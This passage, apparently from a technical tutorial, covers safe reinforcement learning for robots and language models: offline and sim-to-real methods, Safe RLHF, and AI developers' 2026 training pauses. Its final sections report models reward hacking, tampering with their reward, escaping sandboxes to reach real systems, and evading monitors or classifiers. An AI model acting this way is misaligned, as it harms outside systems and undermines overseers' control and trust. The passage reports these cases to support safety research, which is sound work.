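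Its theoretical bound on violations is too loose to be useful for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a KL divergence of only 0.001 between the policies, the bound allows an excess of 894, although the discounted total cost can't exceed 100.

Researchers commonly compare offline methods on DSRL, a collection of datasets from simulated robots and cars. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) explains that the data includes safe and unsafe trajectories, with costs for entering hazards, going too fast, hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. Koirala and colleagues tested several methods on 28 of these tasks, using three cost limits and three random seeds. The table gives average normalised reward, then cost as a multiple of the limit, so a value below 1 is within the limit.

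| Method | Driving (9 tasks) | Safety-Gymnasium (11) | Bullet Safety Gym (8) | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only safe trajectories | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 24 |
| CPQ | −0.06 / 0.06 | 0.19 / 3.48 | 0.33 / 1.12 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.36 / 0.08 | 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.39 / 0.03 | 28 |
| LSPC, reward-seeking version | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.40 / 0.27 | 0.54 / 0.20 | 28 |

FISOR, which aims for no violations, and LSPC both met the cost limit on every task, and LSPC earned more reward on average. CPQ's cost reached 12.5 times the limit on one task, and on the driving tasks CPQ was safe only because it earned almost no reward. LSPC had a similar problem on two tasks in which a car had to reach a button, where its reward was slightly negative.

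Newer results show that the benchmark isn't solved. *DexDICE* (2026) learns from ten high-performing demonstrations, ten safe ones and a large unlabelled dataset. On a revised version of DSRL, its average cost was within the limit for all three groups of tasks, but it met the limit on only 31 of the 38 tasks. Kim and colleagues report state-of-the-art performance for CORSDICE on DSRL.

All these scores come from running the finished policies in a simulator. An owner who has only recorded trips can't check a policy that way, and would have to either trust an estimate from the data or test the policy in the building.

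### What the data must cover

Guarantees for offline learning require the data to cover the states and actions that matter. Full coverage means that no policy visits any state-action pair more than C times as often as the pair appears in the data, where C is a fixed number. For the cautious robot, C is 20, because a policy that always goes fast takes the fast corridor 20 times as often as the data does. In the analysis by Le and colleagues, the possible excess cost grows with the square root of a number similar to C.

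Zhang, Peng and colleagues, in *Safe and Efficient*, argue that full coverage is impractical for safety, because the data would have to include every dangerous action that any policy might take. They require only partial coverage, which compares the data with the best policy that meets the constraint:

d_π*(s, a) ≤ C d_D(s, a) for every state and action.

Here π* is that best policy and C is a constant. For the corridor robot, C is at least 6.67.

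With n samples, their algorithm's excess cost is at most of order 1/((1 − γ)√n), so halving this bound takes four times as much data. The hidden constant grows at least in proportion to C. The proof also assumes that the chosen class of functions can represent the correct weights. The designer can't check even partial coverage before training, because the best policy isn't known yet.

If the earlier robot never used the fast corridor, the data can't show how risky that corridor is. But a policy can sometimes improve coverage and still be safe. A robot that takes the fast corridor on one trip in six averages 0.025 collisions per trip, well within the budget, and reduces the weight on each fast trip from 6.67 to 2. Over 200 trips, it would have about five collisions instead of three, but the chance of recording no collisions in the fast corridor would fall from 35% to about 3%.

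## Moving a policy from a simulator to the real system

If the delivery robot trains in a simulator, its 700 training collisions damage nothing. The robot has to stay within the budget only in the real building, but it has to do so from its first trip there. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "zero-shot" safety, because the agent has never tried the real system.

Moving a policy to the real system is difficult because no simulator is exact. A real floor may be more slippery than the simulated one, or a real motor slower to respond, so the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. A busier building, by contrast, changes only how often each situation comes up.

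### How a small modelling error grows

Let TV be the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Replacing simulated steps with real ones, one at a time, gives a bound on the effect of this mismatch.

Suppose the first step is real and all later steps are simulated. The cost changes only because the policy may land in a different state. Expected future cost lies between 0 and c_max/(1 − γ), so moving a share TV of the probability from the best state to the worst adds at most TV·c_max/(1 − γ). Making step t real as well, counting from zero, adds at most the same amount discounted by γ^(t+1). These discounts sum to γ/(1 − γ), so

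|J_C(real) − J_C(simulated)| ≤ γ c_max TV/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of chances to go wrong, and the other reflects how long each mistake can keep causing harm. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, an error of 0.001 allows up to 9.9 extra units of cost. At an error of about 0.01, the bound reaches 100, which is the highest cost any policy can have, so it no longer excludes any possible cost.

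The bound is realistic for a robot that falls over and can't get up, since one bad step then does harm at every later step, but it is far too pessimistic for a system that recovers. Suppose the fast corridor's collision rate is 0.08 in the simulator and 0.10 in the real building. After training, the robot takes that corridor on 43% of trips, and in the real building it averages 0.049 collisions per trip instead of 0.04.

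With γ = 0.9 and TV = 0.02, the bound on the extra discounted cost is 1.8. But a collision only sends the robot back to the same fork, so each error adds one collision rather than ten, which reduces the figure to 0.18. The error also matters only on the 43% of trips that use the fast corridor, so the true increase is 0.077, less than a twentieth of the bound.

Total variation is also a poor measure for physical systems. If a simulator without randomness always puts a robot 1 millimetre from its true position, the two distributions have nothing in common and TV is 1. As and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, D_W, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Their bound is

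J_C(real) ≤ J_C(simulated) + γL/(1 − γ) × average D_W,

where L is the most that expected future cost can change per unit of distance. The average covers the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, so a policy can lower it by avoiding situations that the simulator models badly. If future cost changes by at most 2 units per metre, the 1-millimetre error adds at most 0.2 when γ = 0.99. At the top of a staircase, however, a millimetre can separate a safe robot from a falling one, and L may be so large that the bound is useless.

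### Randomising the simulator

In domain randomisation, the usual remedy in robotics, the agent trains in many simulators with different friction, mass or motor strength. Each simulator has its own parameters, ξ, drawn from a distribution that the designer chooses. Applied to a CMDP, the problem becomes

maximise E_ξ[J(π; ξ)] subject to E_ξ[J_C(π; ξ)] ≤ d.

This keeps the robot within its collision budget only on average across the simulated floors. Suppose the fast corridor's collision rate is 0.04, 0.10 or 0.16, depending on how well the floor grips, and all three are equally likely in training. The average is 0.10, so the robot again learns to take the fast corridor on one trip in three. If the real floor is the most slippery of the three, the robot averages 0.06 collisions per trip, 50% over budget.

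Domain randomisation can also fail when all the simulators share the same error, even a small one. As and colleagues construct an example in which the agent chooses once between a rewarding action and a cautious one, and then enters either a harmless state or a costly one that it never leaves. In every simulator, the rewarding action leads to the costly state with probability 0.51 and the cautious action does so with probability 0.50. In the real system, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.51. If the budget permits a probability of exactly 0.51, the agent learns the rewarding action and breaks the limit in the real system. Because every simulator has the same error, reweighting them would not help. The error here is 0.01, but the construction works for any small error.

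A wider range of simulators may not help either. For a simulated race car, As and colleagues widened the range of throttle settings from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the policies still broke the constraint when tested on a more detailed model of the car.

### Meeting the budget in every model

A robust CMDP replaces the average with the worst case. The designer specifies an uncertainty set, U, of possible transition dynamics P, and the algorithm solves

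maximise min_(P in U) J(π; P) subject to J_C(π; P) ≤ d for every P in U.

With the three floors above, the robot must stay within budget at a collision rate of 0.16. It can take the fast corridor on 20% of trips, which gives a reward of 6.80 instead of 7.33. If the real floor is in the set, the policy is safe on it.

The problem is hard to solve because the model that is worst for cost may not be the one that is worst for reward. For example, a slippery floor might cause the most collisions while a thick carpet slows deliveries the most. According to As and colleagues, robust methods usually require engineers to change their training software substantially, which has limited their use.

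One approximation is to check the policy against a finite number of sampled models. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the policy to meet its constraints in all the samples at once. The paper proves high-probability safety throughout learning, under regularity conditions, and tests the method in simulation and on a real robot. Too few samples can miss dangerous models. If 10% of the plausible models are dangerous for some policy, 20 independent samples will include none of them about 12% of the time.

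### Adding a cost where simulators disagree

SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, keeps domain randomisation but makes the agent pay for going where the simulators disagree. It works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of simulators and run the policy in each of them.
2. At every step, use n further simulators to predict the next state from the same state and action.
3. Calculate the variance of each component of the predicted state, such as position or speed, and add the variances up to get v(s, a).
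4. Replace the cost c(s, a) with c(s, a) + κv(s, a), where κ is a weight that the designer chooses.
5. Train on the new cost with any CMDP algorithm.

Suppose four simulators predict that a braking car will stop after 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres. The variance is 0.0125, and with κ = 45 the penalty for braking there is 0.56. If all four predict 1.1 metres, the penalty is zero.

The safety theorem follows from the Wasserstein bound. If the penalty is at least γL/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between any simulator and reality, the penalised cost in simulation is never below the real cost. A policy that keeps the penalised cost within budget is therefore safe in the real system. The theorem also assumes that such a policy exists.

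The designer can't check the main condition, because L and the true gap are unknown. As and colleagues prove that v can be used in place of the gap if the real dynamics are close to the average simulator and the predictions always have some minimum spread. Their bound still contains a term for the remaining mismatch that doesn't shrink as n grows, so κ has to be large enough to cover it.

The SPiDR paper compared its method with training in a single simulator, with plain domain randomisation and with RAMU, an earlier robust method by Queeney and Benosman. The first comparison used six simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and tested the agents in conditions they had not met in training. For example, a four-legged robot trained with fixed friction and then ran on surfaces with much less. The race car trained on a simple model that ignored how tyres interact with the ground.

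SPiDR met the cost limit on all six tasks, and neither plain domain randomisation nor single-simulator training did. RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the four tasks with walking robots and a balancing pole, but on the race car only SPiDR stayed within the limit. When As and colleagues varied the number of simulators from 1 to 128 on three tasks, eight or more were enough to keep the policy within the limit. The extra predictions added little to the training time.

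In the second comparison, As and colleagues used real robots. A remote-controlled car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, and harder collisions counted as more serious violations. A Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, had to follow movement commands without bending any joint into the outer quarter of its range, where the robot's legs might strike each other. They ran five trials with the car and ten with each Go1 policy.

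SPiDR met the limit on both robots. Domain randomisation met it in simulation but far exceeded it on both real robots. RAMU followed the commands in only 12% of trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. As and colleagues suggest that RAMU did badly because it trained in just one simulator, and note that it could be combined with domain randomisation.

Training the car in simulation with a tighter cost budget, first 7.5 and then 0, reduced the real cost but left it over the limit. With a budget of 0, the primal-dual algorithm couldn't find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A tighter budget is also just as strict in states that the simulator models well, whereas SPiDR's penalty falls mainly on states that it models poorly.

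These are strong results for a simple change, but ten real-robot trials without a fall are compatible with a true fall rate of up to 26%. The recommended way to choose κ is to start with a large value and lower it until the cost on the real system is close to the budget. The first deployment is therefore safe only if the initial κ is large enough, which depends on how well the designer already knows the simulator's faults.

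### Training on a simplified model

Engineers sometimes leave part of a machine out of the simulator on purpose. A quadrotor moves sideways by tilting, so its tilt affects its position but not the other way round, which makes it a cascade system. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) trains the policy on a model in which the quadrotor takes up any commanded tilt instantly. On the full machine, a low-level controller has to follow the command, and its lag is the modelling error.

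They study the probability of staying in a safe region for T steps. In general, one-step errors add up, so an error of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps could turn certain safety into certain failure. A good controller prevents this because its tracking error, e_t, fades:

e_t ≤ αe_(t−1) + β × (latest change in the command), with α < 1.

An initial error e_0 becomes αe_0, then α²e_0 and so on, and the whole series adds up to at most e_0/(1 − α). Every change in the command fades in the same way. If a tracking error of e shifts the distribution of the next position and speed by at most Le in total variation, then

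P(safe for T steps) ≥ 1 − δ − L(e_0 + βD)/(1 − α),

where δ is the failure probability allowed in training and D is the sum of all changes in the command. With L = 0.1, e_0 = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.2 and D = 1, the last term is 0.06. A designer who can accept a 10% chance of failure should therefore train with δ = 0.04. The bound doesn't contain T directly, but a policy that keeps changing its commands has a D that grows with the length of the task.

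In a simulated test, the quadrotor flew to a goal on the edge of its safe region, so any overshoot counted as a failure. Rabiei and colleagues varied the controller's speed of response and damping, and tried each setting from 100 starting points. Failures occurred only with controllers that were both slow and poorly damped, which also had the largest tracking errors.

This supports the link between tracking and safety but doesn't test the numerical bound. The simulated quadrotor's equations contain no noise, so even a tiny tracking error gives a total variation distance of 1, and no finite L exists. Training also limited the average cost per step to 0.025, while the theorem requires that limit on the total cost of an episode.

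### Transferring a guide instead of a finished policy

The agent may still have to learn its task in the real world. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) develops the two-agent scheme of Yang and colleagues, in which a "guide" trains without any task reward and a "student" learns the real task under the guide's protection. The scheme assumes that everything about the dynamics that affects safety stays the same after the transfer.

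Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) drop that assumption in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They prove that if the guide is safe under all dynamics within some distance δ of its training environment, it is safe under all dynamics in the target's uncertainty set. For this to hold, δ must be at least the distance from the training environment to the furthest member of that set. The proof also requires a mapping from real states to the guide's state space that preserves information about future cost.

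The designer doesn't know the target's dynamics during training, so Zubia and colleagues make the guide robust by disturbing its actions. They compare adding random noise, rewarding the guide for acting more randomly, and using an adversary that tries to maximise cost.

The corridor robot shows how disturbing the actions can protect a policy against an error in the dynamics. If an adversary sends the robot down the fast corridor on 10% of trips, whatever the robot chose, the robot can choose that corridor on at most 26% of the remaining trips without exceeding its budget. With that 26% policy and no adversary, it averages 0.033 collisions per trip, and it stays within budget even if the fast corridor's real collision rate is 0.125.

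After the transfer, the student acts until the first safety cost in an episode, and then the guide takes over, so the guide can't prevent that first cost. The student also earns a reward for imitating the guide, and this reward has a larger weight when the student has been unsafe. In experiments, guides trained with disturbances tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance, and some transfers had no violations.

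A guide can also be so cautious that the student learns nothing from it. Doing nothing, for example, is often safe under any dynamics. Zubia and colleagues therefore reward the guide for covering distance.

### Updating the policy after transfer

A policy that was safe when it was moved to the real system can become unsafe if it continues to learn. Updates that improve its reward on a new task may overwrite what it learned about avoiding danger. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by limiting how far the network's weights may move.

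The designer first labels every state-action pair that could lead directly to an unsafe state. The algorithm then finds a range around each of the policy network's current weights, such that any network with weights in these ranges chooses a safe action in every state that has an unsafe one. It checks this by passing the ranges through the network to calculate the range of possible outputs. After each update, it moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range.

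The check requires the safe actions in a state to have a combined probability above M/(1 + M), where M is the largest number of safe actions in any such state. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. At least one safe action then has a probability above one third, and the unsafe actions together have less than one third, so the most likely action must be safe.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds, with ten training runs each. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with holes in it, and in Poisoned Apple, it collects good apples and avoids bad ones. The positions of the holes or apples changed between the old task and the new one. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard way to limit forgetting, penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task.

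| Environment | Update method | Old task: dangerous states handled safely | Old task: safe episodes | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Unrestricted | 93% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple | EWC | 93% | 100% | 0.86 |
| SafeAdapt on Poisoned Apple | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |

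SafeAdapt kept the policy safe on the old task without reducing reward on the new one, except for a slight drop on an eight-by-eight lake. Its guarantee covers only the old task. If that task is a simulator, the updated policy is certain to avoid the dangers labelled there, but it could still fall into a hole that exists only in the real world. The guarantee carries over if the same actions are dangerous in the simulator and the real world, because the check depends on which actions the policy chooses and not on how the environment responds.

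The method also needs a list of all dangerous states, at least one safe action in each, and a policy that always takes its most likely action. The corridor robot meets neither of the last two conditions, because both corridors carry some risk and its best policy is random.

Two other approaches use real data to reduce the gap. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) estimates the real system's parameters from a limited number of real samples. It bounds the deployed cost by d + L_c ε(N), where ε(N) is the expected error in the estimate after N samples and L_c is a Lipschitz constant for cost. With too few samples, the policy may exceed its budget. Wendl and colleagues keep a backup trained in a simulator in place while the agent learns on the real system. On five simulated tasks, they trained backups under deliberately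 wrong dynamics, and their agent stayed within its limits throughout learning on all of them.

### The price of a larger set

Critics often object that robust methods give up reward to guard against conditions that may never occur. For the corridor robot, how much reward it gives up depends on the highest collision rate the designer plans for in the fast corridor. The last two columns show what happens if the true rate is 0.10 or 0.20.

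| Highest rate allowed for | Share of fast trips | Reward | Collisions per trip, true rate 0.10 | Collisions per trip, true rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33% | 7.33 | 0.040 | 0.073 |
| 0.16 | 20% | 6.80 | 0.028 | 0.048 |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 6.50 | 0.021 | 0.034 |

Allowing for a rate of 0.25 lowers the reward by 0.83 if the simulator was right. A set can also be too large for any policy to be safe across all of it. If it includes a slow-corridor rate of 0.05 too, even the always-slow robot exceeds the budget. Zubia and colleagues suggest looking for the largest set that still has a safe policy. The designer then knows how much error the robot can tolerate, but not whether the real error is smaller.

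In the experiments of As and colleagues, robustness reduced reward only slightly. On the Go1, SPiDR and domain randomisation lost similar amounts of reward when they moved to the real robot. On the car, SPiDR got more reward than domain randomisation because its slower driving kept it from overshooting the goal. Robustness will reduce reward more on some tasks, since a penalty on uncertainty also keeps the agent away from places that are rewarding and safe but hard to simulate.

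The second objection, that the real system may lie outside the assumed set, is harder to answer. The middle row of the table shows that a margin still helps in that case. With a true rate of 0.20, the robot averages 0.048, which is over budget but well below the 0.073 it would average without the margin. SPiDR also stayed within its limits in simulated tests where friction and other conditions were outside the training range.

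But SPiDR measures disagreement between simulators, so it can miss errors they all share. If a real corridor has a door that opens into it and every simulator omits that door, their predictions match, and the robot receives no penalty for driving past the door at full speed.

A designer can try to measure the gap between the simulator and the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) calculates a bound on the gap for each state and control input, which holds with a probability that the designer can set. Sampling the states more densely tightens the bound but requires more computation. Such a bound could replace a guessed uncertainty set with a measured one, provided that the samples describe the system as it will be used. Data collected before a door is installed, for example, would not include the door's effects.

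## Language models trained under safety constraints

Developers can train a chatbot within a harm budget much as they would train the delivery robot. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and the language model is the policy π(y|x), which gives the probability of each response to a prompt. A second model, the cost model, scores the harm of each response.

One prompt and one response make a complete episode, like one of the robot's trips. If D(x) is the share of training prompts that are x, the state-action distribution is

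d_π(x, y) = D(x) π(y|x).

Fine-tuning, the further training of a model that can already write, changes only π. The developer sets D by choosing the training prompts, but users choose the prompts after release. No sensor can detect harmful text the way a bumper sensor detects a collision, so people have to judge which responses are harmful, and the cost model learns from their judgements.

### How Safe RLHF works

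In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to write responses with a high predicted reward. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined RLHF with constrained reinforcement learning in *Safe RLHF*, and believe they were the first to do so.

Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so a crowdworker giving a single ranking has to decide which matters more. Crowdworkers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

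The cost model, C(x, y), learns from comparisons between responses and from a label of safe or harmful on each one. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the model fits

P(y is more harmful than y′) = σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′))

P(y is harmful) = σ(C(x, y)).

A cost of zero is therefore the boundary between safe and harmful. A response with a cost of 2 has an 88% predicted chance of being harmful, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance.

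Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint as C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response. Because reinforcement learning has difficulty guaranteeing this, they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where R is the reward model's score and a lower d is stricter. A primal-dual method then adjusts the multiplier λ as the average cost changes. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that handle images as well as text, updates the logarithm of λ, so the multiplier can shrink but never reach zero. Both methods also penalise the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

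Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, for three rounds. In each round they collected responses from the current model, had crowdworkers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and fine-tuned the language model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer the final model to the original about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

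They also tried seven fixed penalty weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved results on one aim at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged this comparison rather than human evaluators.

### Later versions

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF must train a reward model, a cost model and a language model, which takes a lot of memory and computation. The paper builds its primal-dual method on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty. For the corridor robot, a fixed penalty worked only when it applied to the excess over the budget.

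The last-iterate problem also arises for language models. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) calls last-iterate guarantees for constrained language models an open question and addresses it with optimistic updates like those in ReLOAD.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods, which change the constraint itself. HC-RLHF uses a Seldonian test to give a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates a response. This avoids retraining, but safety depends on using the modified generation procedure, just as a shielded policy's safety depends on its shield.

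### Why harmful drafts are usually affordable

Alpaca-7B gave harmful responses to about half the evaluation prompts, but users don't see the harmful responses a model produces during training. Those responses go to a cost model or a labeller, and the developer can then delete them. Even if a training run produced a million responses and half were harmful, the main expense would still be computing time.

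End-of-training safety is therefore the normal aim for models that only produce text. Unsafe responses during training can still harm the people who read them, so Dai and colleagues held regular meetings to support their labellers' mental health.

Harmful drafts are also useful because the cost model needs examples of harm. The language model produces fewer of them as it gets safer, which is another case of the safety paradox. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues had researchers try to provoke harmful responses (red-teaming) and added the prompts that worked to their set of prompts. The researchers did much the same job as the danger-seeking second policy in FDPI.

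### Harm that the average hides

A cost that can be negative lets safe responses cancel harmful ones. Suppose every safe response has a cost of −2, every harmful one has a cost of 10, and the limit is zero. If a share q of responses is harmful, the average cost is

−2(1 − q) + 10q = 12q − 2,

so the model can meet the limit with one harmful response in six. Lowering the limit to −1 still allows one in twelve. The robot can't do this, because a trip without a collision costs zero and never makes up for a collision elsewhere.

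Counting harmful responses directly would stop the cancelling, but the average could still hide where the harm occurs. If the evaluation prompts were spread evenly over the 14 categories and all the harmful responses fell in one, an overall rate of 2.45% would mean a rate of 34% in that category. RAD's limit on the distribution of costs reduces the cancelling, but a distribution pooled over all prompts doesn't show which users receive the harmful responses.

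Tests on a narrow set of tasks can reveal very high failure rates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company used the hardest tasks in a cybersecurity evaluation to test whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in normal use, did so in 56% of tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Because OpenAI chose these tasks for their difficulty, the failure rate on them is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use, and vice versa.

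### Prompts that users choose

Some users deliberately search for prompts that make a language model misbehave, so the prompts it receives after release can be much worse than the ones in training. In the robot example, the building became more crowded when visiting hours changed, but the visitors weren't trying to cause collisions.

This happened during the Safe RLHF experiment. The model learned to handle most of the safety-related prompts in its training set, but the red team found weaknesses those prompts had missed. The three rounds also covered only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, each response influences the next prompt, so even the training distribution would shift as the model changed.

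OpenAI tests its models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%. If an attacker made five independent attempts at these rates, at least one would get past Sol's refusals with probability 1 − 0.59^5 = 0.93, and past Astra's with probability 1 − 0.915^5 = 0.36. In practice, attackers can improve their chances by learning from each failure, but OpenAI also runs separate classifiers that can block a request or a response.

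Tasks can also become longer than the ones a developer tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. Anthropic, another AI company, had a similar experience with models that gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

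### Where the cost model is least reliable

Like a cost critic, the cost model has to score responses that may not resemble its training data. Dai and colleagues measured how often each round's cost model correctly classified test responses as safe or harmful.

| Cost model | Correct safe or harmful label | Errors per 1,000 responses | Correct ranking of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 95.62% | 44 | 74.47% |
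| Round 2 | 84.54% | 155 | 76.07% |
| Round 3 | 85.88% | 141 | 74.17% |
| All rounds combined | 85.83% | 142 | 70.44% |

The error rate more than tripled in the second round, which added red-team prompts. Harder prompts are a likely cause, but the responses also came from a different model, so the table doesn't show how much each change contributed.

Errors of this size make rare harm hard to measure automatically. If 2.45% of responses are harmful and the classifier is right 85.88% of the time on both safe and harmful responses, it would flag about 16% of all responses, and about seven out of eight of those would be harmless. The human labels are therefore much better evidence for the final 2.45% than the cost model's scores would be.

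Training also steers the model toward these errors, as it does with a cost critic. If a language model can answer a dangerous request in ten harmful ways, and the cost model independently misses each with probability 0.14, the cost model has a 78% chance of missing at least one. The penalty for moving away from the original model limits this effect, and collecting new labels from the current model in each round corrects some of the errors.

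Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during training in February 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was earning a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. The model had also begun writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the training environments.

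Anthropic found other faults too. When it froze changes to its production environments for about a month that spring, it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms.

Anthropic then tested the effects of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its assigned task and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. A faulty training signal can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the tasks where the fault occurs. Anthropic adds that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment.

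### When training includes tools

A model that can use tools may run programs, edit files or connect to other computers. Each tool call is an action, and the state includes everything the model has changed so far. Deleting a harmful command afterwards doesn't undo its effects, so failures during training are acceptable only if a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, contains their effects.

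The longer a training run, the more reliable the sandbox must be. Suppose a model attempts to leave its sandbox once in 100,000 episodes, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.01. In a million episodes the developer should expect ten attempts, with about a 10% chance that at least one succeeds. The 10% figure assumes the attempts succeed or fail independently, but a single flaw in the sandbox could let all ten through.

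In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had reached real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's agents had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported three incidents, which it traced to a misconfigured environment run by an outside evaluator. Training runs can rely on isolation similar to that used in evaluations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in September an OpenAI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

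Anthropic's response included a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if the model appears to be probing or escaping its test environment. For robots, such a mechanism is called a shield. For reinforcement learning, Anthropic modified the classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Penalizing detected violations can teach a model to stop committing violations or to commit ones the detector misses. A capable language model might be able to choose violations that go undetected, whereas the robot with the faulty bumper sensor couldn't choose which collisions its sensor missed.

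*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's expanded monitoring of training and evaluation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes. A monitor this slow can limit the damage but can't prevent the first harmful action. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which gives some idea of how much computation safety during training requires.

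OpenAI also says it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger these safeguards. Wagener and colleagues designed their method, SAILR, with the same aim.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on 18 August. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when the company restarted it under new safety and security requirements. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning but kept some environments off until staff could review them or an improved classifier was ready.

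OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after the incident with the public chatbot. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked. Later that month, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

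Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom, the company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

These pauses are relevant because they change when a model has to be safe, although none of the companies' statements about them describes a constrained MDP or a multiplier. OpenAI wrote in August that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which is closer to training-time safety than to the usual aim for text-only models.

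### Making a safety case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument about a system's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI treats them as a long-term goal because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse.

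The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed safeguards. Developers would review training data, tune automated graders to penalise cheating, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter. A monitor would automatically pause a run before it led to harm. Because models may behave differently when they recognise a test, developers would also track how often this happens and set thresholds for blocking a run.

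These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also covers the later stages. It includes containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

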